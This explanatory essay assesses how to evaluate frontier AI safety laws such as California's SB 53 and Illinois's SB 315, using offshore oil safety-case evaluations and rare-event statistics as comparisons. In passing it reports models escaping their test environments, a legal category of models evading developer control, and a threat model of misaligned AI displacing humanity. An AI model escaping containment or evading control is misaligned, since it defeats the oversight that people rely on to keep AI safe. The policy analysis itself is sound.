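# Evaluating frontier AI safety regulation when catastrophes are rare or unprecedented

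## Frontier AI rules, safety cases and what it means to evaluate them

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law that governs the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that train them. Its chief purpose is to prevent catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted such laws since September 2025, the European Union has its own requirements for the largest models, and the leading developers publish safety policies. Evaluating these rules means finding out whether they make a catastrophe less likely. No catastrophe of the kind these laws describe has happened yet, so evaluators cannot start from an accident record, as they would with most safety rules. Regulators of offshore oil platforms faced a milder form of this problem because major accidents there are rare but do occur. Decades later, it is still hard to say how much the rules reduced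 them.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident (statute text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision to commit a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. A thousand separate frauds that added up to more than a billion dollars would not qualify either, because they are not one incident. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

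### Safety cases and safety case regimes

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

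A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public. Its claim might be that the model cannot give an unskilled person useful help in attacking a power grid. Its evidence might be that testers set the model 50 hacking exercises and it completed three easy ones. The argument connecting them would be that every exercise the model failed is simpler than the corresponding step in a real attack, and that the testers pushed the model at least as hard as a criminal could, so a model that fails the exercises would fail at the attack. The argument leaves the most room for dispute, because a reader can accept all 50 results and still doubt that the exercises resemble an attack on a power grid. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI template in which a similar claim, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, rests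 directly on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

Their larger complaint is that AI safety cases, as researchers have sketched them so far, mostly come at the end of development: the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues for release. Safety engineers start the case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In aerospace, the three authors write, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights without crashes are only part of the case. They reject the reply that advanced AI is too new for the older methods. Whoever is right, the difference matters for evaluation, because a case written at the end can be no better than the final round of tests.

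Under a safety case regime, an operator must submit a safety case and the regulator must accept it before operation begins. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry works under one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the regulations aim to reduce the risks that major accident hazards pose to the offshore workforce. The usual alternative is prescriptive regulation, in which the rule names the measure. A prescriptive fire rule might require a door of a certain thickness every 20 metres, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A safety case regime sets the goal and leaves the operator to show how its own design meets it. That suits complicated or fast-changing technology, where the operator knows more than the rule-writer. But it also makes the regime harder to study, because two platforms can satisfy the same regulation by quite different means, and the inspector has to judge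 an argument rather than take a measurement. When nobody judges the argument seriously, the result is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely justifies decisions the operator has already made.

### Developer frameworks and the laws

A developer framework is a company's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. A typical provision might bar the company from releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen unless it adds filters that block such requests and tightens security around the model. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework." The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks.

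SB 53 made this custom a legal duty for large developers. Each must publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, handling of risks from models it uses only internally, and security for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone who copies them has the model). The developer must then follow its framework. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

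Companies largely choose what goes into their frameworks. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A company can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a modest framework can therefore comply fully, while a safer rival breaks the law by falling short of its own more ambitious commitments.

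The state laws closely resemble one another. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

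| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations; the heavier duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above 500 million dollars | All: publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers. Large: publish and follow a framework, summarise catastrophic-risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
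| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at universities is exempt | Much as in California, without the whistleblower chapter. Large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Much as in California. Large developers also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay for a yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026. Disclosure statement and whistleblower duties from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
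| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Providers of the most capable models on the EU market; the Act presumes that a model qualifies above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |

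None of the three state laws sets up a safety case regime. In California, a developer publishes its report before or at release, and no official has to approve anything. New York and Illinois come slightly closer, since a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners, addresses and contact persons, and contains nothing about whether the model is safe.

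The Illinois audit is a more substantial step. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the laws of California and New York and parts of the EU AI Act, under which developers generally assess and disclose their own risks. An Illinois auditor must have access to unredacted material and no financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied.

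### From rule to harm

A rule can affect harm only through a chain of effects:

rule → developer activity → safeguards → level of risk → harm

SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe how it secures unreleased model weights and then to follow that description. The rule may change developer activity by leading the company to hire security staff and cut the number of employees with access to the weights. If this work is done well, the weights will be harder to steal, which means the safeguard is stronger. A stronger safeguard should lower the chance that a criminal group obtains the model and uses it to cause a catastrophe, and over a long enough time, a lower chance means less harm.

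Each link needs its own evidence. Dated budgets, internal decisions and interviews with staff can show what the company did and whether the rule was the reason, but testing whether the new security works requires someone to try to break in. Keeping out hired intruders does not establish the level of risk, which also depends on how many real intruders there are, how skilled they are and what they could do with the model. Analysts cannot observe risk directly, so they have to estimate it from these factors. They can observe harm, but they would need many harmful events to learn about risk from it.

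A safeguard can also work while the overall risk rises. For example, if better security cuts the chance that a theft attempt succeeds from 2 percent to 1 percent, but attempts rise from 10 to 30 a year because the models have become more valuable, expected thefts increase by half, from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic because frontier models do become more capable from one generation to the next.

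The rule in that example should be judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Without better security there would have been 0.6 expected thefts a year, so the rule left the risk at half what it would otherwise have been, even though the risk rose. Similarly, a patient who takes a cold remedy may feel well within a week, but most colds pass in a week anyway, so the recovery alone cannot show that the remedy helped.

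Attribution is the related task of showing that the rule, rather than some other change, caused an observed difference. If a town installs a speed camera in the same month that a bypass opens, and crashes fall, the fall could be due to the camera, the bypass or both.

Evaluating a rule by counting harms requires a base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind happens per unit of exposure, estimated from past cases. A cyclist who has had one puncture every 500 kilometres for years can soon tell whether new tyres are better, but a cyclist who has never had a puncture cannot learn much from another 500 kilometres without one. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

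Evaluators therefore turn to intermediate outcomes, the measurable steps between a rule and the harm it should prevent. Doctors do the same when they check whether a pill has lowered a patient's blood pressure instead of waiting to see whether the patient has a stroke. The method is only as reliable as the link between the intermediate outcome and the harm. Long medical experience supports the link between blood pressure and strokes, but the link between the strength of an AI safeguard and the chance of a catastrophe is supported mostly by reasoning.

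Safety specialists sort such measurements by when they become available. A lagging indicator counts harm or loss of containment that has occurred, such as the number of kitchen fires in a household. A leading indicator measures, before anything goes wrong, whether safeguards are in place and working, such as whether a smoke alarm sounds when tested.

Tests of the models themselves are either capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it is made to try its best, or propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do when it has a choice. A driving examiner learns whether a candidate can keep to the speed limit, which is capability, but not whether the candidate will do so alone on an empty road, which is propensity.

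### Obedience, behaviour and risk

People who ask whether an AI law "works" may be asking whether developers obeyed it, whether it changed what they did, or whether it lowered the risk. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Obedience is the easiest to check, given access. The Illinois audits check it directly. Outsiders have less information in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This list omits the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. But the developers write those summaries themselves, so the group is largely right about the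 lack of an outside check. Even a perfect audit of whether a company followed its framework would not show that the framework was any good.

Whether the law changed behaviour depends on what developers would have done without it. Several developers had frameworks before SB 53, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the law did anything. Better evidence would be that the law led a company to add a safeguard it had not planned, or to keep one it had planned to drop. Overlap between the laws makes it even harder to attribute a change to any one of them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will deploy the same models in those states and everywhere else. If a company tightens its security in 2028, the cause could be California's law, an Illinois audit,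 European enforcement, a large customer or a recent break-in.

Whether risk fell is the hardest thing to establish, and California's legislature did not promise that it would. The stated intent of SB 53 is to create more transparency, with safety depending "in part" on the care that developers take. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, also presents it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that view, an evaluator should also ask whether the law has given officials new information they can use. SB 53 could do this in its first years without any measurable change in risk.

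## What evaluations of offshore safety cases found

On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, ignited and set off explosions that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and his report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. One of them led to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, which set up the offshore safety case regime for platforms and mobile rigs. The rules took effect on 31 May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

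The new rules replaced a prescriptive system that the Department of Energy had enforced, so the offshore industry got a new regulator and a new kind of regulation at about the same time. That alone makes it hard to tell which change made a difference.

### The regulator's own evaluation

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) at first planned to evaluate the regime after it had been fully in force for two years, in late 1997 or 1998. The Health and Safety Commission, to which HSE reported, did not want to wait that long, so HSE published *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* in 1995, before the last deadline had passed. HSE did two of the evaluation's five studies itself, using its records of assessing safety cases. It paid the University of Aberdeen to do the other three, partly because it thought people would speak more frankly to outsiders.

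The Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies that had duties under the rules. Nine of the companies acknowledged that the rules had directly influenced their safety management systems, the procedures and responsibilities a company uses to control its risks. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was the Cullen Report.

That second answer is hard to interpret because the regulations put Cullen's recommendations into law. Suppose a company read the report in 1991 and rewrote its procedures. Cullen may have persuaded it, in which case it would have made the change without any regulations. Or it may have made the change because it expected the regulations. The managers' answers do not show which explanation is right. Some managers gave other reasons, such as a fashion for integrated management methods, and one called the arrival of the rules a "happy coincidence." Managers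 within the same company sometimes disagreed about what had changed and why. The researchers had no time to check the managers' accounts against company documents or practice offshore.

They also collected questionnaires, mostly at heliports, from 1,102 offshore workers. Of these, 72 percent said requiring an accepted safety case for every installation made them more confident that risks were under control. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so the workers' confidence is not strong evidence about the documents.

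HSE then tried to quantify the risk, using 13 safety cases with enough data to compare an installation before and after its operator's planned improvements. Each gave the yearly chance that an individual worker would be killed. Multiplying this by the number of workers gives the expected deaths per year, called the potential loss of life. For example, the operator of one steel platform from 1978 estimated the individual risk at 3.9 in 1,000 before the work and 0.83 in 1,000 after it. About 310 people worked there, counting the half on shore leave at any time, so expected deaths would fall from about 1.2 a year to about 0.26. Across all 13 installations, expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 percent.

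This was a forecast of what would happen once the operators had finished the work, not a fall in actual deaths, and the operators and their contractors had done the calculations. HSE's summary nevertheless listed "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk," while the annex with the figures used the more cautious phrase "predicted potential." HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is true of some errors. If a model's estimate is twice the real risk both before and after the work, the percentage fall is still right. But if an operator overestimates how long a new fire wall will hold, the error affects only the "after" figure and exaggerates the improvement.

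The 13 installations also covered only about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, and HSE chose them because their data were usable. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the fall. Their owners were already modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons, and might have made some of the same improvements under the old rules.

### The assessors' notes

The evaluation's best evidence that the regime itself changed anything is HSE's correspondence with companies. When an assessor had a serious concern about a safety case, HSE sent the company a formal issue note. A Level 1 note raised a problem that the company had to resolve before HSE would accept the case, and a Level 2 note raised one that might prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995 HSE had sent 13 Level 1 notes and 575 Level 2 notes, and companies had resolved all but 43 of them.

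An evaluator can use these notes to trace a change to its cause. An assessor asked one rig owner to justify the route to the lifeboats in a fire, and the owner agreed to add heat protection. On a floating platform, a concern about the mooring system led the operator to replace six mooring lines. Another rig owner could not show that the risks to its workers were tolerable and would not commit to upgrades. It withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. In each example, the company acted after a regulator raised a specific problem. The company might have acted anyway, but this is much more direct evidence of the regulator's influence than a manager's recollection of what influenced a whole management system.

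HSE looked at the responses in a limited number of cases and found that about 10 percent of notes led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45 percent led the company to clarify its argument, and 45 percent led it to send more information. If the sample was typical, the 588 serious notes led to roughly 60 tangible improvements.

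That figure could understate what assessment achieved. A company that expects an expert to read its safety case has a reason to fix problems before submitting it, and those fixes never appear in a note. HSE thought this indirect effect might be as large as the direct one or larger, but could not measure it. The number of notes is also a poor guide to safety over time. It fell after May 1994, when HSE changed how it used them, and assessors normally discussed a concern informally before putting it in writing.

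The American state laws on frontier AI will not produce a comparable record, because no official assesses a developer's safety argument before release.

### Why HSE would not credit the rules alone

HSE concluded that the rules appeared to be having a positive effect, but that they were unlikely to be the only cause of the fall in risk. Companies were also responding to the disaster, other laws, technical guidance and commercial pressure, and HSE could not separate these influences. A regulator evaluating its own rules has an interest in finding that they worked, so HSE's reluctance to claim all the credit is some evidence that they were not the only cause.

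Part of the difficulty was that companies had acted in anticipation of the rules. The inquiry had discussed safety cases in detail, and Cullen's recommendation that Britain require them was public from November 1990. Nineteen companies in the Aberdeen survey reported spending £878 million more than normal on safety between 1988 and 1992, before the safety case rules applied. More than half, £465 million, went on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 regulation required. The remaining £412 million or so paid for fire protection, structural changes, safety studies and similar work. Some of this was a response to the disaster and some was preparation for the coming rules, and the companies found it difficult to separate the two.

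When companies anticipate a rule, its effects have no clear starting date. Suppose an industry has 100 dangerous leaks a year before a disaster. Companies see a new law coming and cut leaks to 80 a year by the time it takes effect, then to 70 afterwards. An evaluator who measures from the date the law takes effect will find a fall of 12.5 percent and miss the improvements companies made because the law was coming. One who measures from the disaster will find a fall of 30 percent, but will credit the law with everything companies did out of shock or because their insurers demanded it. With real data, the evaluator would not know how much of the initial fall from 100 to 80 was due to the coming law.

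The same thing can happen with AI laws. In Illinois, for example, the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 2028. If a developer tightens its security in 2027 to prepare for its first audit, the improvement will be part of the baseline in a comparison of 2027 with 2028.

### Counting gas leaks

HSE expected that only the future accident record would allow firmer conclusions about risk. Major accidents were too rare to provide much of a record, so *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by the University of Aberdeen economists Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, examined hydrocarbon releases from 1995 to 2011 instead. These are escapes of oil or gas, which can cause a fire or explosion if they meet a spark, as on Piper Alpha. British waters had 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major.

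They grouped installations by type, location, water depth and age, and counted the releases in each group each year. Their basic model was:

ln(expected releases) = constant + b × year + effects of type, location, depth and age + ln(number of installations)

The last term accounts for group size, since a group of 20 platforms will have more leaks than a group of 10, other things being equal. The controls matter because the North Sea fleet changed over the period. For example, installations in water deeper than 100 metres had more releases than those in shallower water, so a shift towards deeper water could hide an improvement in safety. The researchers were interested in b, which should be negative if the safety case regime steadily reduced risk.

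Leaks fell by an estimated 3.2 percent a year under a Poisson model, the standard choice for counts of events. The leaks varied more than a Poisson model assumes, so the researchers also fitted a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation, and estimated a fall of 3.6 percent a year. At either rate, leaks would have been 40 to 45 percent lower in 2011 than in 1995.

This result is less certain than it looks, because the downward trend was no longer statistically significant in either version of the model once Acheampong and colleagues added the oil price. They had good reason to add it, since the price affects how hard companies run their platforms and how much they spend on maintenance. But oil also became much more expensive over these years, so the effect of the price is hard to separate from the effect of time passing.

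The timing of the improvement makes it harder to attribute to safety cases. The researchers also estimated each year separately instead of fitting a steady trend. After controls, releases stayed within about 8 percent of their 1995 level from 1996 to 2004, then fell to about 40 percent below it by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which the paper does not explain. Most of the improvement therefore came more than a decade after the rules took effect. Safety cases may work slowly, but Britain had also revised the regulations in 2005, and much else in the industry could have changed in ten years.

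Even a steady and robust decline in releases would not have shown that the rules caused it, because the rules took effect in 1993 and the analysis begins in 1995. The analysis can show that releases fell under the safety case regime, but without earlier data it cannot show whether they fell faster than under the old one.

The researchers also had no data on what operators spent on maintenance or how HSE chose which installations to inspect. Both could affect leaks, and the rules could have changed both. The paper concludes that the decline reflects companies' and the regulator's commitment to the regime's principles. That is plausible, and the raw figures do show a marked fall in major releases, but the regression shows only that leaks became less common while the regime was in force.

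### Safety cases without a regulator

One study from outside Britain has data from before safety cases were introduced. *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry* (Ali, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Hull, examines a national drilling company in the Middle East where Ali worked. The country recommends safety cases but does not require them, and no regulator checks them. Six of the company's onshore rigs received safety cases in late 2015, so Ali could compare the two years before with the two years after.

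| Six onshore rigs | 2014–15, before | 2016–17, after |
|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 4 | 4 |
| Other incidents | 28 | 35 |

He found no reduction. The increase in other incidents was not statistically significant either (p = 0.489, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time).

With so few accidents, however, the study could easily have missed even a large benefit. Suppose the safety cases had halved the rate of major accidents, so that the expected number on the six rigs in the second period was two instead of four. If accidents happen independently, there would still be about a one in seven chance of four or more.

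The six onshore rigs had no control group. The thesis's four control rigs, which had no safety cases, worked offshore, and Ali compared them with two other offshore rigs that had used safety cases for years. If the company reported incidents more honestly after 2015, which Ali acknowledges is possible, the count could have risen while the rigs became safer. Ali also judged for himself how serious each near miss could have been.

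It is hard to tell from two years of incident counts whether a safety case helped, as one rig's record shows. In 2016, after the rig had received its safety case, a fire killed one worker and burned five others. A supervisor reported that managers then enforced the safety case much more closely. The rig had no recorded incidents in 2017. The safety case may have helped once people took it seriously, the fire may have frightened everyone into being careful, or the rig may have gone a year without incidents by chance.

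Ali's survey of rig supervisors is in some ways more informative than his accident counts. Of the 42 who completed it, 32 said there were gaps between what the safety case required and what happened on the rig. Twenty-six said they had not read the whole document, which could be hundreds of pages long. Yet 35 thought the industry still needed safety cases. The thesis therefore tested the effect of a company acquiring a safety case much more than the effect of its staff following one.

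For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the British regime, where HSE could refuse a safety case and stop an installation from operating. Ali cites the safety researcher Hopkins, who argues that a safety case may be worthless without scrutiny by an independent regulator. The thesis's findings are consistent with that view but cannot confirm it, because the study had no regulated rigs for comparison. Most AI developers' safety cases also lack scrutiny by an independent regulator, which makes them more like the drilling company's than the British ones.

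Other work that Ali reviews is about as inconclusive. In research for HSE published in 2006, Fenning and Boath looked at similar rules for hazardous sites on land and found no tangible sign that they had reduced the risk of major accidents. The European Commission suggested in 2011 that safety cases could halve the number of major accidents, but Hopkins objected that the figure was poorly supported.

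### What the offshore evaluators had

Offshore engineers have past disasters to study. Ali lists 14 on installations around the world between 1979 and 2015, which killed 788 people through capsizes, blowouts, fires and a collision. A regulator can check whether a new safety case deals with each of these. People who evaluate AI rules have less to go on, because there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to check a developer's plans against.

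The technology offshore was also fairly stable. The oldest of HSE's 13 installations dated from 1968 and was still in use in the 1990s, so its operator could estimate the risk on the same structure before and after an improvement. AI developers replace their models far more often. Offshore evaluators also had a physical precursor that they understood, since oil or gas has to escape before it can burn on deck. They could count thousands of leaks without waiting for a disaster. Nobody has yet established which AI incidents, if any, are precursors to a catastrophe in the same way.

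None of this made it much easier to find out what effect the rules had. Britain applied them to all its offshore installations, so there were no similar platforms under the old system for comparison. The risk estimates came from the regulated companies. HSE was still returning to the question of the rules' effect in later reviews. Earlier record-keeping could have filled only one of these gaps, the lack of data on leaks from before the rules. In Illinois, audits don't begin for more than a year, and researchers could use that time to record how well developers' safeguards work now. But developers already know that the audits are coming, so even that baseline would include some of the law's effect.

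## Why the absence of an AI catastrophe shows little

No publicly known event up to early December 2026 appears to be a catastrophe as the three state laws define it. There is no official count yet. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report every year, starting on 1 January 2027, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), which covers the recommendations for tougher rules that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, mentions dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments but describes catastrophic events as a future risk.

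An AI catastrophe could also have happened without anyone knowing that AI was involved. If criminals used a frontier model to plan a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage, and investigators never discovered the model's role, nobody would count the attack as an AI catastrophe.

### How much risk a quiet record allows

A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can't conclude that the operation is never fatal. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a formula for such cases, which statisticians call the rule of three. If something has not happened in n operations, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the limit is 3 percent.

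The 3 comes from asking how high the risk could be before such a good record became surprising. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of r a year, independently of one another, the chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−rt). The upper limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5 percent:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so rt = 3.0 and r = 3/t

In this version, with a rate over time instead of a probability per operation, the formula also works for short periods.

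| Period without a catastrophe | Length | 95 percent upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to SB 53 taking effect | 2.8 years | 1.1 a year |
| From SB 53 taking effect to early December 2026 | 11 months | 3.3 a year |
| The whole period since GPT-4 | 3.7 years | 0.8 a year |
| Ten years (hypothetical) | 10 years | 0.3 a year |

A rate of 0.8 catastrophes a year would mean about a 55 percent chance of at least one in any given year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but the absence of a catastrophe so far does not alone rule it out.

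These figures are limits, not estimates, and are easy to misuse. The limit for the 11 months under SB 53 is three times the limit for the period before it because 11 months is shorter than 2.8 years, not because the law tripled the risk. The limit will also fall every year without a catastrophe, whether or not the law has any effect. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare interventions can produce incoherent assessments, and comparing AI risk before and after a law would be a clear example.

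### Comparing a rule that works with one that does not

A better method is to ask how much more likely a record without catastrophes would be if the rule worked than if it did nothing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year without a rule, and the rule has either cut it to 1 percent or had no effect. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe.

- If the rule works, the chance of ten quiet years is 0.99^10, or 90.4 percent.
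- If the rule does nothing, the chance is 0.98^10, or 81.7 percent.

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.11, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. After ten years without a catastrophe, an evaluator who began with even odds should think there is about a 52.5 percent chance that the rule works, up from 50 percent.

Someone who starts at even odds that the rule works would need a likelihood ratio of 20 to become about 95 percent confident, and that would take about 295 years without a catastrophe. Even if the rule worked exactly as hoped, the chance of going that long without one would be only about 5 percent.

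Even if the rule removed the risk entirely, ten quiet years would favour the hypothesis that it works by a factor of only 1.22, because ten quiet years were likely without it. Quiet years are informative only when the risk without the rule is high. For example, if the rule cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 20 percent to 10 percent, ten quiet years would favour that hypothesis by a factor of 3.2.

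These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits AI. Developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so the absence of a catastrophe in 2023 is weak evidence about the risk from 2027's models. Outcomes in different years are also related, because a serious incident may lead every developer to tighten its security, and a weakness that several developers share may keep the risk high for years.

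A good safety record can mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful launches before the disaster of 1986, and that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. Nine successes in nine launches are statistically compatible with a risk of up to 28 percent per launch. Even that limit holds only if the tenth launch was like the others, but it took place on an unusually cold morning, which stiffened the rubber seals in the boosters.

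### Rare and unprecedented events

The risk of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than the risk of a major oil platform accident, which is rare but has happened before. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, so there is no past rate to use and no agreement about which other events are similar enough to estimate one from. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing comparable events the reference-class problem.

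*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example of how much a reference class can help. Radiologists give patients a contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body show up on a scan. An old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives only an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk.

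But doctors know more than that, because the two agents are similar. Winkler and his co-authors therefore start with a prior, a statement of how likely each level of risk seemed before the new data. It has an average risk of 0.15 percent, the same as the old agent's, and a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 0.75 percent. Combining this with the data from the 167 patients lowers the estimated risk to 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that it is below 0.11 percent. Most of the difference between 1.8 percent and 0.11 percent comes from what doctors already knew about the old agent.

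Evaluators of frontier AI have no comparable older technology whose record could inform their prior. Choosing a neutral prior doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians use several, and with few observations they give very different answers. For ten trials without an event, Winkler and colleagues found that the upper limit on the event's probability ranged from almost zero to 24 percent, depending on which supposedly neutral prior they chose. If each trial is a year, ten years without a catastrophe would leave an evaluator with roughly the opinion already built into the prior.

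Some critics conclude that nobody should put numbers on these risks. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that parts of the event have precedents even if the whole event is new. He divides human extinction from AI into three steps: somebody builds an AI more capable than humans, it fails to share human goals, and it displaces humanity. Forecasters can estimate the probability of the first step from earlier AI progress, the second from existing systems that pursue the wrong goal, and the third from extinctions caused by invasive species, then multiply the three.

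Tokson is right that this is better than having no method, since it lets people see which step they disagree about. But multiplying the probabilities also compounds their errors. Suppose a forecaster gives the steps probabilities of 30, 20 and 10 percent, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The product is 0.6 percent. If each figure could be three times too low or too high, the answer could be anything from 0.02 to 16 percent. The choice of precedents is also open to dispute, because it isn't obvious that a computer program resembles an invasive species more than it resembles a new kind of industrial machine.

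Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a third view, that new risks usually resemble old ones much more than people admit. It is skeptical of most claims about autonomous AI but accepts that criminals and governments could use AI to do great damage, and it favors studying the specific ways a disaster could happen. For AI-assisted hacking, evaluators can draw on many past cyberattacks, but they have much less to draw on for a model that evades its developer's control, which is also on SB 53's list.

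### What quiet years and a single catastrophe can show

Years without a catastrophe do count against claims that the risk is very high right now. If AI catastrophes had averaged about one a year since GPT-4's release, the chance of seeing none by now would be only about 2.5 percent.

Most serious forecasts are harder to refute by the absence of a catastrophe. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over a decade is about 1 percent a year. According to a Turkish news report, *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (Webtekno, 2026), Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation's board estimated in September that the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control was 4 percent within one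 year and 15 percent within three. He acknowledged that the estimates were subjective. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a 20 percent chance that AI alignment problems would make normal life impossible within a year.

The table compares each forecast with the view that there is no risk, assuming that the evaluator initially considers the two equally likely and that no catastrophe occurs during the forecast period.

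| Forecast | Factor in favour of "no risk" | New probability of "no risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10 percent in ten years | 1.11 | 53 percent |
| Christiano, 4 percent in one year | 1.04 | 51 percent |
| Christiano, 15 percent in three years | 1.18 | 54 percent |
| Shlegeris, 20 percent in one year | 1.25 | 56 percent |

A quiet 2027 would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss any of these people. Shlegeris's figure implies that a quiet year is four times as likely as a disastrous one. But if a forecaster gave a 20 percent chance of disaster every year, five quiet years in a row would be about three times as likely on the sceptic's view as on the forecaster's. The forecasts describe events far worse than the laws' threshold of 50 casualties. If smaller disasters would probably come first, their absence is some additional evidence against the higher figures.

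A catastrophe would be more informative than a year without one, but it would not prove that a rule had failed. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent without the rule and 1 percent with it, so a catastrophe is twice as likely if the rule does nothing. After a catastrophe, an evaluator who began with even odds should lower the probability that the rule works from 50 to 33 percent. It would then take about 68 years without another to bring that probability back to 50 percent. But even if the rule works as intended, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years is nearly 10 percent.

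Investigators could learn much more from how a catastrophe happened than from the fact that it happened. They would need to find out whether the law applied, whether the developer obeyed it, and whether obeying it would have prevented the harm. For example, SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a catastrophe caused by a lawful federal operation would be little evidence of whether the law works for the risks it covers.

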